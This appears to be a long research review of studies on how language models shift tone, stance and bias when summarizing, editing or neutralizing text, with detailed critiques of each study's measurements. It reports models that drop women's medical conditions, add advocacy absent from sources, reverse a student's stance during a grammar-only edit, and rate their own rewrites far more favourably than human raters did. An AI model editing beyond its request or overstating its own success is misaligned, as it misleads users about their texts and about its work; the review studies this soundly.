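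| Word | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The word "text" is so common because Gemma often began a woman's summary by saying that the text described her needs, but began a man's by stating his needs directly. From one record, Gemma wrote that a man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same record described a woman, Gemma wrote that she was independent "despite her limitations". In another pair of summaries, Gemma listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19, but wrote that the woman had "health complications". Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses across all the models' summaries, so Gemma mostly omitted women's conditions rather than inventing men's.

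Few words in the table are evaluative in themselves, and a sentiment score alone could have wrongly suggested bias against men. Two sentiment classifiers rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative, but councils allocate care according to need, so a more negative summary could help a man get more care. Rickman dropped a third classifier because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the source texts.

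The overall differences in subject matter were modest. Gemma used about 5% more physical-health words and 8% more mental-health words for men than for women. Rickman's tests of these totals overstate the certainty because they treat every word as independent, even though each record produced several summaries. The evidence for individual words is stronger, because Rickman also required a significant result in a second analysis that accounted for which record each summary came from. Summaries of about 400 synthetic records showed a similar pattern, with differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3.

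Llama 3's good result may not hold for other material, since Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias when Llama 3 summarized Wikipedia content. Results also vary with what researchers measure. When Steen and Markert swapped genders in news stories, gender had little effect on which people the summaries mentioned, but it affected the details models invented. One model called an executive with a woman's name her company's first female executive, which the story did not say.

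### Swapping politicians

Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles from 2020 and 2021, using 157,648 that mentioned only Trump and 85,952 that mentioned only Biden. Three of the four summarizers they tested write their own sentences. These three named Trump less often than Biden when the article was otherwise identical, and were less likely to use the word "administration" in summaries of the Trump versions.

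Zhou and Tan rightly decline to call these differences anti-Trump. Being named less often is an advantage in an article about a scandal. Zhou and Tan also counted names and titles, not evaluative words, and some of the differences reflect what the models had learned about the two men. For example, most of the models associated Biden with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president.

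*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports a related test, in which researchers attach different parties' names to a motion and prompt models to vote on it. Favoritism toward a named party was generally small to moderate but varied substantially between models, as did the gender differences in the care records.

### Political studies without a swap

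Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, tested whether models' default summaries are more like pro-Democratic or pro-Republican ones. They had four models, all now old, write all three kinds of summary for 20,344 US news articles about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. They then measured how often a classifier could tell the default summaries from each partisan set. If the classifier is right 80% of the time with the Democratic set and 84% with the Republican set, their index is 80 − 84 = −4, which means the default summaries are more like the Democratic ones. The average index was negative for every topic, from −2.05 for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63 for guns.

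The index doesn't use the source articles, so a faithful summary of a left-leaning article would count toward a Democratic bias. The index also depends on how well the model imitates each party. A model that wrote mild Democratic summaries and exaggerated Republican ones would get a negative index even if its default summaries were balanced. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) compares neutral headlines about failed UN resolutions with supportive and opposing ones, and it shares this second weakness.

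The most persuasive evidence from Vijay and colleagues is a single example, in which the model summarized a news article about hoax calls reporting shootings at schools in New Mexico. The default summary mentioned the "urgent need for gun control", in almost the same words as the pro-Democratic summary. A news report about hoax calls is unlikely to have contained that plea, so the model probably added it.

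In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models combine several news articles into one summary. The articles cover 181 events, each reported by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They scored the summaries on five measures of fairness: the share of neutral sentences, the balance between political viewpoints, how closely that balance matches the sources, the share of people and organizations that the summary keeps, and whether sentiment toward the most prominent of them stays the same. Medium-sized models generally did best. The sentiment measure is the closest of the five to a test for evaluative shifts, and prompts that asked for fairness hardly improved it.

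In a separate test of political lean, Huang and colleagues gave the models equal numbers of left, center and right articles and used a classifier to label the summaries. They expected a fair model's results to be split evenly among the three categories. Right-leaning content exceeded left-leaning content for 10 of the 13 models, and centrist content never exceeded 22.3%.

However, the articles' labels come from ratings of their publishers, while the summaries' labels come from the classifier. Suppose the classifier labels left-wing articles 60% left, 5% center and 35% right, centrist ones 30%, 20% and 50%, and right-wing ones 25%, 5% and 70%. The last row of this table shows the average it would report for an equal mix of articles that nobody had rewritten at all:

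| Text | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B summaries | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B summaries | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B summaries | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Unchanged articles, invented classifier | 38% | 10% | 52% |

The invented figures include no shift, yet they nearly reproduce Llama 3's result. To rule out classifier error, Huang and colleagues would need to report the classifier's scores for the source articles. Classifier error explains the large gap between Gemma and Qwen less well, because both models summarized the same articles. That gap suggests a real difference in their output, though the difference could be in style as well as in politics.

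In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write from a requested perspective. Nine models summarized 1,000 articles in four ways: faithfully, from the center, from the left and from the right. One of the nine, Gemini 3 Pro, then labelled every summary. It labelled 95% of Grok 4's left-wing summaries as left and 83% of its right-wing ones as right, compared with 89% and 61% for GPT-5. Most summaries that missed their target received the label "center".

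Every model had more success writing left-wing summaries than right-wing ones. Either the models write weaker right-wing prose, or Gemini needs stronger signals before it labels a text right-wing, and one judge's labels aren't enough to tell which. Kennedy and colleagues advise interpreting the results relative to that judge. A model that is bad at writing right-wing summaries on request also doesn't necessarily shift ordinary summaries to the left.

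### The judge's own lean

Party names affect how model judges label text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and presented each one without a party name and with each of four party names. Four language models labelled each statement's stance on immigration as positive, negative or neutral. The models were 13.9 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive when it was attributed to the Greens, and 17.2 points more likely to label it negative when it was attributed to the far-right Freedom Party.

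Human coders had done the same in an earlier experiment, but only with the Greens and the Freedom Party, while the language models also reacted to the two centrist parties. In a statistical model that matches the human study, the Green label raised positive ratings by about 46 points for the language models and 22 for the people. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain because the estimates of 13.9 and 46 are so far apart.

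The labels may be correct, because a vague promise of "objective" immigration policy can mean different things when different parties make it. But in a swap test, a judge that can see the names could report a difference between two equally critical summaries. Hiding the names helps, unless other details reveal the party.

A judge can also misplace the political center. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three control texts to three judges from across the political range. On a scale where positive means left, the left-wing text averaged 50.1, the right-wing text −62.3 and the balanced text 15.5. A summary that scored 15 might therefore be balanced, although the control text may itself have leaned slightly left. The judges agreed closely (kappas of 0.84 to 0.91), but agreement doesn't rule out a shared lean. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) also uses judges with different politics, which is sensible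 but works only if their leans cancel out.

### From "left-leaning" to "shifted left"

To show that a model moved a text to the left, researchers have to score the source and the summary with the same instrument and find that the summary is further left. They also need evidence that the instrument works the same way on articles and summaries. Kennedy and colleagues' faithful summaries show why. Gemini's label matched the article's original label for only 38% to 44% of them. But Gemini also agreed poorly with the original labels when it read the articles themselves (a kappa of about 0.2), so a summary that perfectly preserved an article's politics could easily get a different label.

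Uneven sources can also change the apparent direction of a shift in party stance, as they did for fear in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. Articles that criticize Republicans outnumber those that favor them by 3,368. In Chrome's summaries, that surplus fell to 2,739, a drop of 629. For Democrats, it fell from 1,384 to 975, a drop of 409. Measured by the size of the drop, Chrome helped Republicans more, although it softened a smaller share of the criticism aimed at them.

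### Are the asymmetries real?

The swap studies provide the best evidence that the shifts favor one party or group. Comparisons of several models on the same articles also help, such as the one that found that Edge differed from the other browsers.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave recent models the same request about paired topics, such as socialism and capitalism, and had a judge look for unequal rhetoric. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering narrower criticisms instead. On a scale where higher scores mean more equal treatment, seven leading models scored between 25% and 47%.

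Paired topics such as socialism and capitalism aren't identical, so a fair writer could criticize them differently. The score also doesn't show which side benefits. But when Phan and colleagues trained a small model to be more consistent, its score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% according to a judge not used in the training, so differences between the topics can't explain all of the original inequality. The tasks were requests for praise or criticism, however, and the result may not apply to summaries, which are constrained by a source text.

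The argument that political asymmetries are artifacts is strongest for the claim that models push news to the left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites Vijay and colleagues as showing a consistent pro-Democratic bias in summaries. Huang and colleagues cite the same study only to support the point that summaries are not neutral, since most of the models they tested appeared to lean right. Vijay's and Huang's studies used different models and articles, so both could be correct. But neither study scored its source articles and summaries with the same political classifier, so neither shows which way the models moved the text.

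Some models respond differently to texts that are identical except for a name or gender, and Gemma's care summaries are a clear case. It remains unproven that models generally shift political news to the left. To test for favoritism toward a party, researchers could swap the party names in texts given to current summarizers and hide the names from the people coding the summaries. Testing for favoritism toward a party's ideas would require a second set of texts, in which the same party argues for opposite policies in matching language.

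## Studies of paraphrase and editing

Researchers studying how models reword text have mostly given them looser tasks than strict paraphrase, such as revising an essay or improving an argument. In these tasks, it is harder to tell when a changed judgment is an error, because a good editor may have reasons to alter an argument.

### Essays written with a model's help

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use as they liked. Afterwards, they classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who had the model generate less than 40% of their text, and in some cases none, and the other 27 as heavy users.

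A model judge, GPT-4o, labelled each essay as arguing for, arguing against or taking no side. The share that took no side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the control group. The published test statistic suggests that the shares were about 71% for heavy users and 42% for the control group.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money may have been happier to let a model write the essay, and would probably have written a noncommittal one anyway. The 68.9% figure therefore doesn't come from a randomized comparison, which would compare all 55 people with access to the 45 without. If the light users took no side as often as the control group did, the shares taking no side would be 56% with access and 42% without, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time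 in six.

Self-selection would have to be strong to explain the whole result, though. If access to the model had no effect, 42% of the 55 essays would take no side, so only about 14% of the light users' essays could do so, which is possible but would be surprising. The model probably had some effect, but the experiment doesn't show how large it was.

The experiment also doesn't show that the essays misrepresent their writers, as Abdulhai and colleagues suggest they do. The questionnaire before the task asked about AI and writing habits but not about money, so there is no record of what people believed about money beforehand. In one published transcript, a heavy user asks for an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The model had suggested similar ideas, but the user chose that thesis. Heavy users said their essays were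 less creative and much less in their own voice, which is better evidence that the essays lost the writers' style than that they lost the writers' opinions.

### Essays revised by their authors and by models

The second part of the study avoids self-selection by starting from finished drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. They used five instructions:

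- revise the essay
- rewrite it at a similar length
- revise it for grammar
- finish it from the first paragraph
- expand on its ideas

Abdulhai and colleagues call the second instruction "minimal" editing, but the prompt contains the words "Rewrite this essay", which invite a full paraphrase. The last two instructions ask for new content, so it is not surprising that the results include added evaluative language.

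The table compares the students' own revisions with the models' revisions under the general instruction.

| Measure | Students | Models | What a change can reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in embedding | small, in varied directions | large, mostly in one direction | facts, evaluation, style or length |
| Divergence in word frequencies | about 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.48 on average for Claude Haiku, more for GPT-5 mini | vocabulary of any kind |
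| Positive words | typically under 5% | up 37% to 54% | evaluation or subject matter |
| Negative words | typically under 5% | up 24% to 38% | evaluation or subject matter |
| Adjectives | typically under 5% | up 57% to 90% | style, sometimes evaluation |
| Pronouns | typically under 5% | down 40% to 60% | style |

The divergence measure is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often, and it rises as their word use differs more. The positive and negative words come from the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a list that links English words to emotions.

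The rise in emotion words is the most relevant of these results to evaluation, but part of it may be a side effect of changes in style. Deleting 40 pronouns and articles from a 500-word essay would raise its rate of emotion words by about 9% without adding any. The measured increases are much larger, so the models probably did add emotional vocabulary, but contrary to the paper's introduction, they did not roughly double it. Like other word lists, the lexicon also can't distinguish the writer's judgment from reports of good or bad news.

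Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of edits that change a writer's stance. In one draft, a student reasons that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concludes that perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to revise the draft for grammar, Claude Haiku made three changes that grammar did not require. It changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which contradicts the conclusion it kept. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a clause about waiting until the country can "truly reap their advantages".

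An example can't show how common such reversals are. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the edits move essays toward supporting self-driving cars, but they don't count how many of the 86 essays changed sides. Some of their longer samples show milder changes. One student was "wary" of self-driving cars and would not buy one. GPT-5 mini kept that refusal under all five instructions but made it conditional in three versions, with phrases such as "at this time" or "until those safeguards are in place". The student's own revision strengthened the opposition, adding a thesis that society should not popularize the cars at all. The model therefore weakened the opposition slightly compared with the first draft, but a great deal compared with the student's revision.

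The expert's comments also make the grammar results harder to interpret, because they covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. They therefore conflicted with the instruction to fix the grammar. Without the comments, grammar edits shifted the essays by an average of 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini on one embedding measure. With the comments, the shifts were about three times as large, at 0.033 and 0.042. A model that only corrects grammar therefore seems to change much less than the headline result implies, though an edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence even when the average shift is small.

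In a third part of the study, Abdulhai and colleagues compared peer reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detector classified as human-written and one that it classified as model-written. The average score was 4.43 in the model-written reviews and 4.13 in the human-written ones, a gap of 0.3 points, although the abstract describes it as a full point. The gap is a difference in evaluation, but it provides little evidence about paraphrase because a review has no source text whose judgment it should preserve.

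### What an embedding distance measures

In the study's maps, the students' revisions scatter in all directions, while the models' revisions move together into an area that no student's essay occupies. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret this as a change in meaning. The maps come from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

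Two texts can be similar in topic, facts, vocabulary, tone or sentence structure. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested which of these matters most. In one example, the original text describes charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface, a near-copy changes "magnesium" to "beryllium", and a wordier version keeps magnesium but rephrases everything else. Across 8,327 such sets, a small embedding model gave the factually altered copies an average similarity to the original of 0.99, compared with 0.83 for the faithful rewordings. It ranked the altered copy closer to the original in 99.58% of cases.

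The rewordings were also about five times as long as the originals, and longer ones scored lower, so length explains part of this gap. But even among the rewordings that added the least length, the altered copy was closer by an average of 0.12. After Adeola trained the model to put facts first, it still scored the altered copy as closer about 70% of the time.

Negation can also have little effect on similarity scores. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences that differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their similarity is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises it to 0.98.

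An embedding distance can't separate a change in evaluation from a change in style. Replacing "regime" with "government" in a long article would probably move its embedding very little, while a more formal rewrite with the same opinions could move it a long way. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports a change in style when models rewrote personal stories. The models used fewer clauses that narrate events (d = −0.31), but the effect almost vanished (d = −0.01) when the prompt asked them to preserve the writer's voice.

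The maps are good evidence that models change essays more than students do, and more uniformly. To find out whether the models' shared direction of change involves approval of self-driving cars, researchers would have to code the essays for evaluative language.

### How one essay can produce an average of 628%

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, measured evaluation more directly, though still crudely. They asked six models to improve argumentative texts and compared the originals with the rewrites on 57 measures. They discarded the output of two models as barely legible. Their closest analysis of tone uses polarity scores, from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), for a version of Llama 3.1 that was given three examples of improved arguments.

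The average polarity fell slightly, from 0.132 to 0.114. But Huber and Niklaus also expressed each text's change as a percentage of its original polarity:

percentage change = (new polarity − original polarity) / |original polarity| × 100

By this measure, the average change was an increase of 628.55%, while the median was a decrease of 14.59%.

The conflict comes from dividing by numbers close to zero. Suppose the polarity scores of nine essays fall from 0.150 to 0.120 and the score of a tenth rises from 0.001 to 0.081. The average falls from 0.135 to 0.116, much as it did in the study. The first nine scores each change by −20%, but the tenth changes by +8,000%, because its rise of 0.08 is 80 times its starting value. The average percentage change is therefore +782%, and the median is −20%.

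One text could have produced the published average. The percentages that Huber and Niklaus report imply about 769 texts. If one of them rose from 0.00002 to 0.1, its increase of nearly 500,000% would add about 650 percentage points to the average. They identify a text with a polarity of almost zero in one collection, and without it the average change there is −11%. Yet they also interpret the high overall average as a sign that positive changes are rare but strong. The formula does not support that interpretation, and positive changes were not rare, since 27% of the texts had positive shifts of more than 20%.

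Subtracting the two average scores avoids the problem and gives a fall of 0.018 on a scale two points wide. Huber and Niklaus say in one place that models make the tone more negative and in another that Llama makes it more neutral. The average text began slightly positive, so a fall toward zero fits both descriptions. The texts that began negative would distinguish the two, because neutralizing would raise their scores toward zero and adding criticism would lower them further.

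The German texts in the study became much more positive, though they were scored with a different instrument. The slight fall was found in English arguments using one polarity score, so it can't support a general rule about how models edit.

### More emotional words, but a more neutral tone

Abdulhai and colleagues found more emotional language after editing, but Huber and Niklaus found a slightly more neutral tone. The topic is unlikely to be the main reason for this difference, because three of the five collections in *CLEAR* are successive drafts of the same student essays on self-driving cars.

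Counting words and measuring net polarity can give different results for the same rewrite. Suppose an essay has 30 positive words and 20 negative ones. Its balance, the difference divided by the total, is (30 − 20) / 50 = 0.20. If a model raises both counts by 40%, to 42 and 28, the essay contains 20 more emotional words but its balance is still 0.20. A polarity score that accounts for word strength can move toward zero while the counts rise. For example, an editor who replaces "deadly" with "risky and problematic" uses two negative words instead of one, but both are milder.

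This doesn't fully reconcile the studies. Abdulhai and colleagues found that positive words rose more than negative ones, so the balance would look slightly more positive by their counts alone. The rest of the difference could come from the models or the prompts. Llama worked from examples of improved arguments and usually shortened the longer texts, while the newer models in the other study revised or expanded essays, often with an expert's comments. Scoring both sets of rewrites with both instruments would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

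"Neutral" also means different things in the two studies. In the experiment on money and happiness it means taking no side, and in *CLEAR* it means a polarity near zero. An essay can call poverty "devastating" and wealth "liberating" and still decline to say whether money leads to happiness.

### Do small shifts accumulate?

A small shift matters more if later rewrites add to it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested whether they do by running 100 chains of 100 steps from each starting text. At each step, they gave the latest version of the text to a fresh copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash, with no memory of earlier steps, and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. This instruction is a request for a summary, and one 195-word news story shrank to about 50 words, so the chains test repeated summarizing more than paraphrase.

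One starting text set out three viewpoints on how organizations should handle personal data, each introduced by a phrase such as "One perspective emphasizes". By the end, an average of 0.91 of the three viewpoints remained. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number levelled off. The measure counts a viewpoint as present if the text contains at least two of its keywords, so it may miss viewpoints expressed in other words.

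Omitting a viewpoint changes the content, but keeping it without its attribution presents someone else's judgment as the writer's own, which appraisal theory counts as a change in engagement.

A model judge also rated how strongly each text advocated a course of action, from 1 for balanced description to 5 for explicit prescription. The average rose from 1.04 to 1.88, which Ghafouri and Ferrara call still low, but the standard deviation rose from 0.20 to 1.46. If 73 texts scored 1, 20 scored 4 and 7 scored 5, the average and standard deviation would almost exactly match the published figures. So most chains may have added no advocacy while a substantial minority added a lot. The score doesn't record which side a text favors, and all 100 chains began from the same text, so the result can't establish a systematic shift in one direction.

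A separate test checked whether the chains retained more from one side of a debate. It used one text on housing and one on campus speakers, each with two arguments for a proposal and two against. After 100 steps, the texts retained 19% of the key terms from the arguments in favor and 20% from those against. Arguments that Ghafouri and Ferrara had classed as strong kept 25% of their key terms, while weak ones kept 14%. On these two issues, retention differed much more by the strength of the argument than by its side.

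The early losses and later plateau suggest that shifts accumulate only up to a point. Suppose a text starts three points above a model's usual tone and each rewrite closes 20% of the remaining gap. The text moves 0.6 points after one rewrite, about 2 after five and almost 3 after twenty, then levels off. Multiplying the first shift by twenty would predict a change of 12 points. Nobody can tell from a single rewrite whether a model's shifts will level off or keep growing at the same rate.

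*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how certain a text sounds after models paraphrase it repeatedly. Most of the change in scientific findings came in the first pass, but sentences from radiology reports kept changing in later passes. Claude 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one pass and 40% after five. The figure after five would have been 67% if every pass had given each sentence a fresh 20% chance of a lasting increase.

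The instruction can also matter more than repetition. Ghafouri and Ferrara started other chains from five social media posts about changing jobs, each expressing a different emotion. The judge still recognized disgust, the most openly moral of the five, in only 16% of texts after ten steps and 4% after a hundred. It now labeled most of the others as hope or anxiety, but it had to choose one of the five emotions, so even a text with almost no feeling left received a label. It still recognized anxiety in 96% of chains after a hundred steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara then told the model to share the text with a human reader, and after that single rewrite the figure was 27%.

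## What happens when models are asked to neutralize

When a user asks a model to neutralize a text, attenuation is the task rather than an error. The model can still fail by leaving slant in place or by distorting facts while removing it. Researchers need a written standard of neutrality to judge the results, and several have used Wikipedia's.

### Wikipedia's policy and its edits

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy tells editors not to state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, and not to state facts as opinions. It also tells them to prefer nonjudgmental language and to indicate how prominent opposing views are. The rule against stating facts as opinions is easy to forget, but an editor who changes "the sky is blue" to "some observers believe that the sky is blue" makes the article less neutral.

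Editors often cite the policy when they change a sentence, which gives researchers a biased version and a corrected one to compare. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early work on these pairs. In 2013, Marta Recasens and colleagues studied edits in which a single word was responsible for the bias. People who saw the old sentence identified that word 37% of the time, and the researchers' program did so 34% of the time. In 2020, Reid Pryzant and colleagues built the much larger Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus from 423,823 revisions made between 2004 and 2019. They trained a model whose rewrites matched the editors' versions in 46% of cases.

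Pryzant and colleagues sorted the biased wording into three types:

- Framing bias is subjective or one-sided wording, such as "pilfered from" where "based on" would do.
- Epistemological bias makes a claim sound more or less believable, as "claimed" does beside "said".
- Demographic bias takes something for granted about a group, for example that all programmers are men.

The first two correspond roughly to attitude and engagement in appraisal theory.

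The corpus covers only the part of the policy that concerns language, so a model trained on it can't learn when an article gives a viewpoint too little space. Each pair also records one editor's decision at one time, and editors disagree with one another. Over three years, Wikipedia's entry on clean coal technology contained 39 distinct facts, which editors rewrote 142 times.

### GPT-4 as a Wikipedia editor

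Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models could apply the policy from a written description. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

The models were poor at recognizing bias. Given 300 sentences, half from before a neutrality edit and half from after, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Medium were right 58% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. Without examples, GPT-3.5 labeled 83% of the sentences biased. The models seemed to rely on conspicuous words. GPT-4 flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite", although the insult was the advertisement's and not the writer's. A model that made this mistake when neutralizing text would tone down accurate reporting. The models also did badly on biased sentences without conspicuous words, such as "the bill protects americans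 against discrimination based on their genetic information", where the editor presumably objected to "protects".

GPT-4 did better at rewriting sentences that an editor had already flagged. Ashkinaze and colleagues used the editor's version as the reference and compared the words the model removed with those the editor removed. Recall is the share of the editor's removals that the model also made, and precision is the share of the model's removals that the editor also made.

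One sentence in the test begins "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used by residents of Java", and adds that people think the language is out of date. The editor removed "unfortunately". In one of its versions, GPT-4 also removed "unfortunately", but it changed "especially" to "possibly" and "they think" to "it is perceived as". If small words such as "they" are not counted, GPT-4 removed three words, one of which the editor had removed. Its recall is therefore 100% (1/1) and its precision is 33% (1/3).

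Across 200 sentences and four prompts, recall averaged 79% and precision 37%. The prompts traded one for the other:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite, changing as few words as possible | 47% | 67% |
| Rewrite | 37% | 77% |
| Criticize the sentence, then rewrite it, changing as few words as possible | 36% | 82% |
| Criticize the sentence, then rewrite it | 29% | 89% |

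Neither measure counts the words that a model adds. In the Java example, "possibly" casts doubt on an explanation that the editor had left unchanged, and three more hedges would not have lowered the precision. This matters because GPT-4 added an average of 8.0 words per sentence and removed 5.8, again leaving out small words, while the editors added 1.4 and removed 2.4. When two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites by hand, they found no invented facts, but they found needless hedges and attempts to present both sides. The model added a warning that the level of support can vary when it rewrote a sentence about which operating systems support a feature.

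The answer key also has faults. One article stated that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which is a stronger medical claim, while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services for" in another. Both count as departures from the key. "Claims to treat" implies doubt, which GPT-4's instructions said to avoid, but "provides services for" is arguably the most neutral of the four wordings.

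Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked 147 American crowdworkers to compare GPT-4's rewrites with the editors', without telling them which was which. These readers chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. But GPT-4 had also corrected grammar and style, and smoother prose may sound more impartial. The crowdworkers also saw the changes marked, so a heavily edited sentence could look more thoroughly neutralized. The result shows that ordinary readers liked the rewrites, but not whether the rewrites followed the policy.

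### Grading a rewrite with the detector that guided it

Most systems for neutralizing news use a detector to find biased passages and a model to rewrite them. The detector is also a tempting choice for grading the rewrites.

In *Neutralizing the Narrative*, Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) first tested how well six models detected bias in American crime news. GPT-4o mini did best, matching the majority of five human raters on 92.5% of paragraphs. But its kappa was only 0.72, which, combined with the 92.5% agreement, implies that about 85% of the paragraphs were unbiased. A program that always answered "no bias" would therefore have scored about 85%. The raters also assessed the model's scores while giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

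Kuo and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the paragraphs flagged as moderately or extremely biased, with three different prompts. The first covered the journalist's own wording. The second also covered biased quotations, which the model had to replace with milder paraphrases. The third added an emphasis on neutral, abstract language. Human raters and GPT-4o mini itself then judged whether any bias remained. The table shows the share of paragraphs they judged free of bias.

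| Prompt | Moderate bias, people | Moderate bias, GPT-4o mini | Extreme bias, people | Extreme bias, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.2% | 84.4% | 32.1% | 74.4% |
| Second | 55.4% | 84.8% | 44.2% | 72.0% |
| Third | 56.4% | 90.0% | 44.8% | 86.4% |

The model rated its own work far more favorably than the human raters did. On extremely biased paragraphs, the model's approval rose by 14.4 percentage points from the second prompt to the third, while the human raters' approval rose by 0.6. Anyone choosing a prompt by the model's score would have picked the third, even though people saw almost no improvement.

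The figures from human raters may understate the prompts' effect a little. A rater can see a paragraph about a racist attack as biased because of what happened, and no rewording will change that. But both sets of figures probably overstate the effect slightly, because some of the flagged paragraphs were never biased and would have passed after any paraphrase. Testing ordinary paraphrases of the same paragraphs, with no request to remove bias, would show how many would have passed anyway.

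*AutoJourn*, a system by Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2026), writes news articles from online discussions and then neutralizes them. A classifier trained on labelled news sentences gives each sentence a probability of being biased. A small model trained on the Wikipedia corpus rewrites the sentences the classifier flags, and a GPT model takes over if the first rewrite isn't neutral enough. In an evaluation on mostly Wikipedia sentences, the probability of bias fell by 82.1% and 84.7% for two small models, and by 91.5% when the GPT model was available as a fallback.

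These scores come from the same classifier that first flags the sentences. If the classifier detects certain adjectives but misses blame implied by a sentence's grammar, a rewriter that deletes the adjectives will score nearly perfectly and leave the blame unchanged.

Repeated attempts widen the gap between measured and actual success. Suppose a rewriter fixes 60 of 100 biased sentences, and the detector passes those 60 and 10 of the 40 that are still biased, for a measured success rate of 70%. If the system keeps rewriting the other 30, with the same odds each time, until they all pass, measured success will reach 100%, although about 14 of the 100 sentences will still be biased. A fallback that runs when a detector flags a rewrite works in much the same way, so part of AutoJourn's gain from 84.7% to 91.5% could come from biased sentences that the detector misses.

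Ghosh and colleagues also report that the rewrites closely resemble the neutral reference versions, scoring about 0.96 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share. But neutrality edits are usually small, so a program that changed nothing could score just as well. For example, if an editor cuts one word from a 28-word sentence, the original scores about 0.98 against the edited version.

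Three rewrites in one of the system's own reports show more clearly what it does. In a sentence about sanctions and tariffs, "these contentious dynamics" became "these dynamics", which lost the information that people were arguing. In another, "serves as a poignant example of" became "illustrates", which is an improvement by most standards. In the third, about farming and trade with China, the system cut "careful" from "a careful blend of diplomacy" and put "US-China" in lower case.

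### Undoing a known edit

In the inversion test in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Yi Liu asks models to undo known changes to 60 news articles, so the test doesn't rely on a detector's output.

Each article is 180 to 260 words long and comes with a list of 6 to 10 basic facts. A language model, GLM-5.2, wrote nine altered versions of each article, 540 in total. Each version favors or disfavors one person or organization in the story by changing either the evaluative words, the grammar that shows who acts, or the order of the information. Each kind of change comes in three strengths. GLM-5.2 had to keep every fact and record every edit.

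Three other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6, then read one article, were told it might have no problem, and reported the kind and direction of any slant. Each model then received the same article with its own report and wrote a faithful version with as little framing as possible. The models never saw the original article or the record of edits.

The rewrites scored between 0.834 and 0.840 for preserving facts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But DeepSeek reversed only 4.4% of the edits, Kimi 5.4% and Qwen 6.8%.

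| What GLM-5.2 changed | Edits per article, by strength | DeepSeek reversed | Qwen reversed | Kimi reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative words | 2, 4 or 6 | 4.7% | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Grammar of who acts | 1, 2 or 3 | 6.1% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Order of information | from one small move to a reordered article | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

Evaluative words were the easiest change to detect, but no model reversed them more often than changes in grammar. Changes in order were the hardest for all three models to reverse. Letting the models reason at length before answering made no consistent difference.

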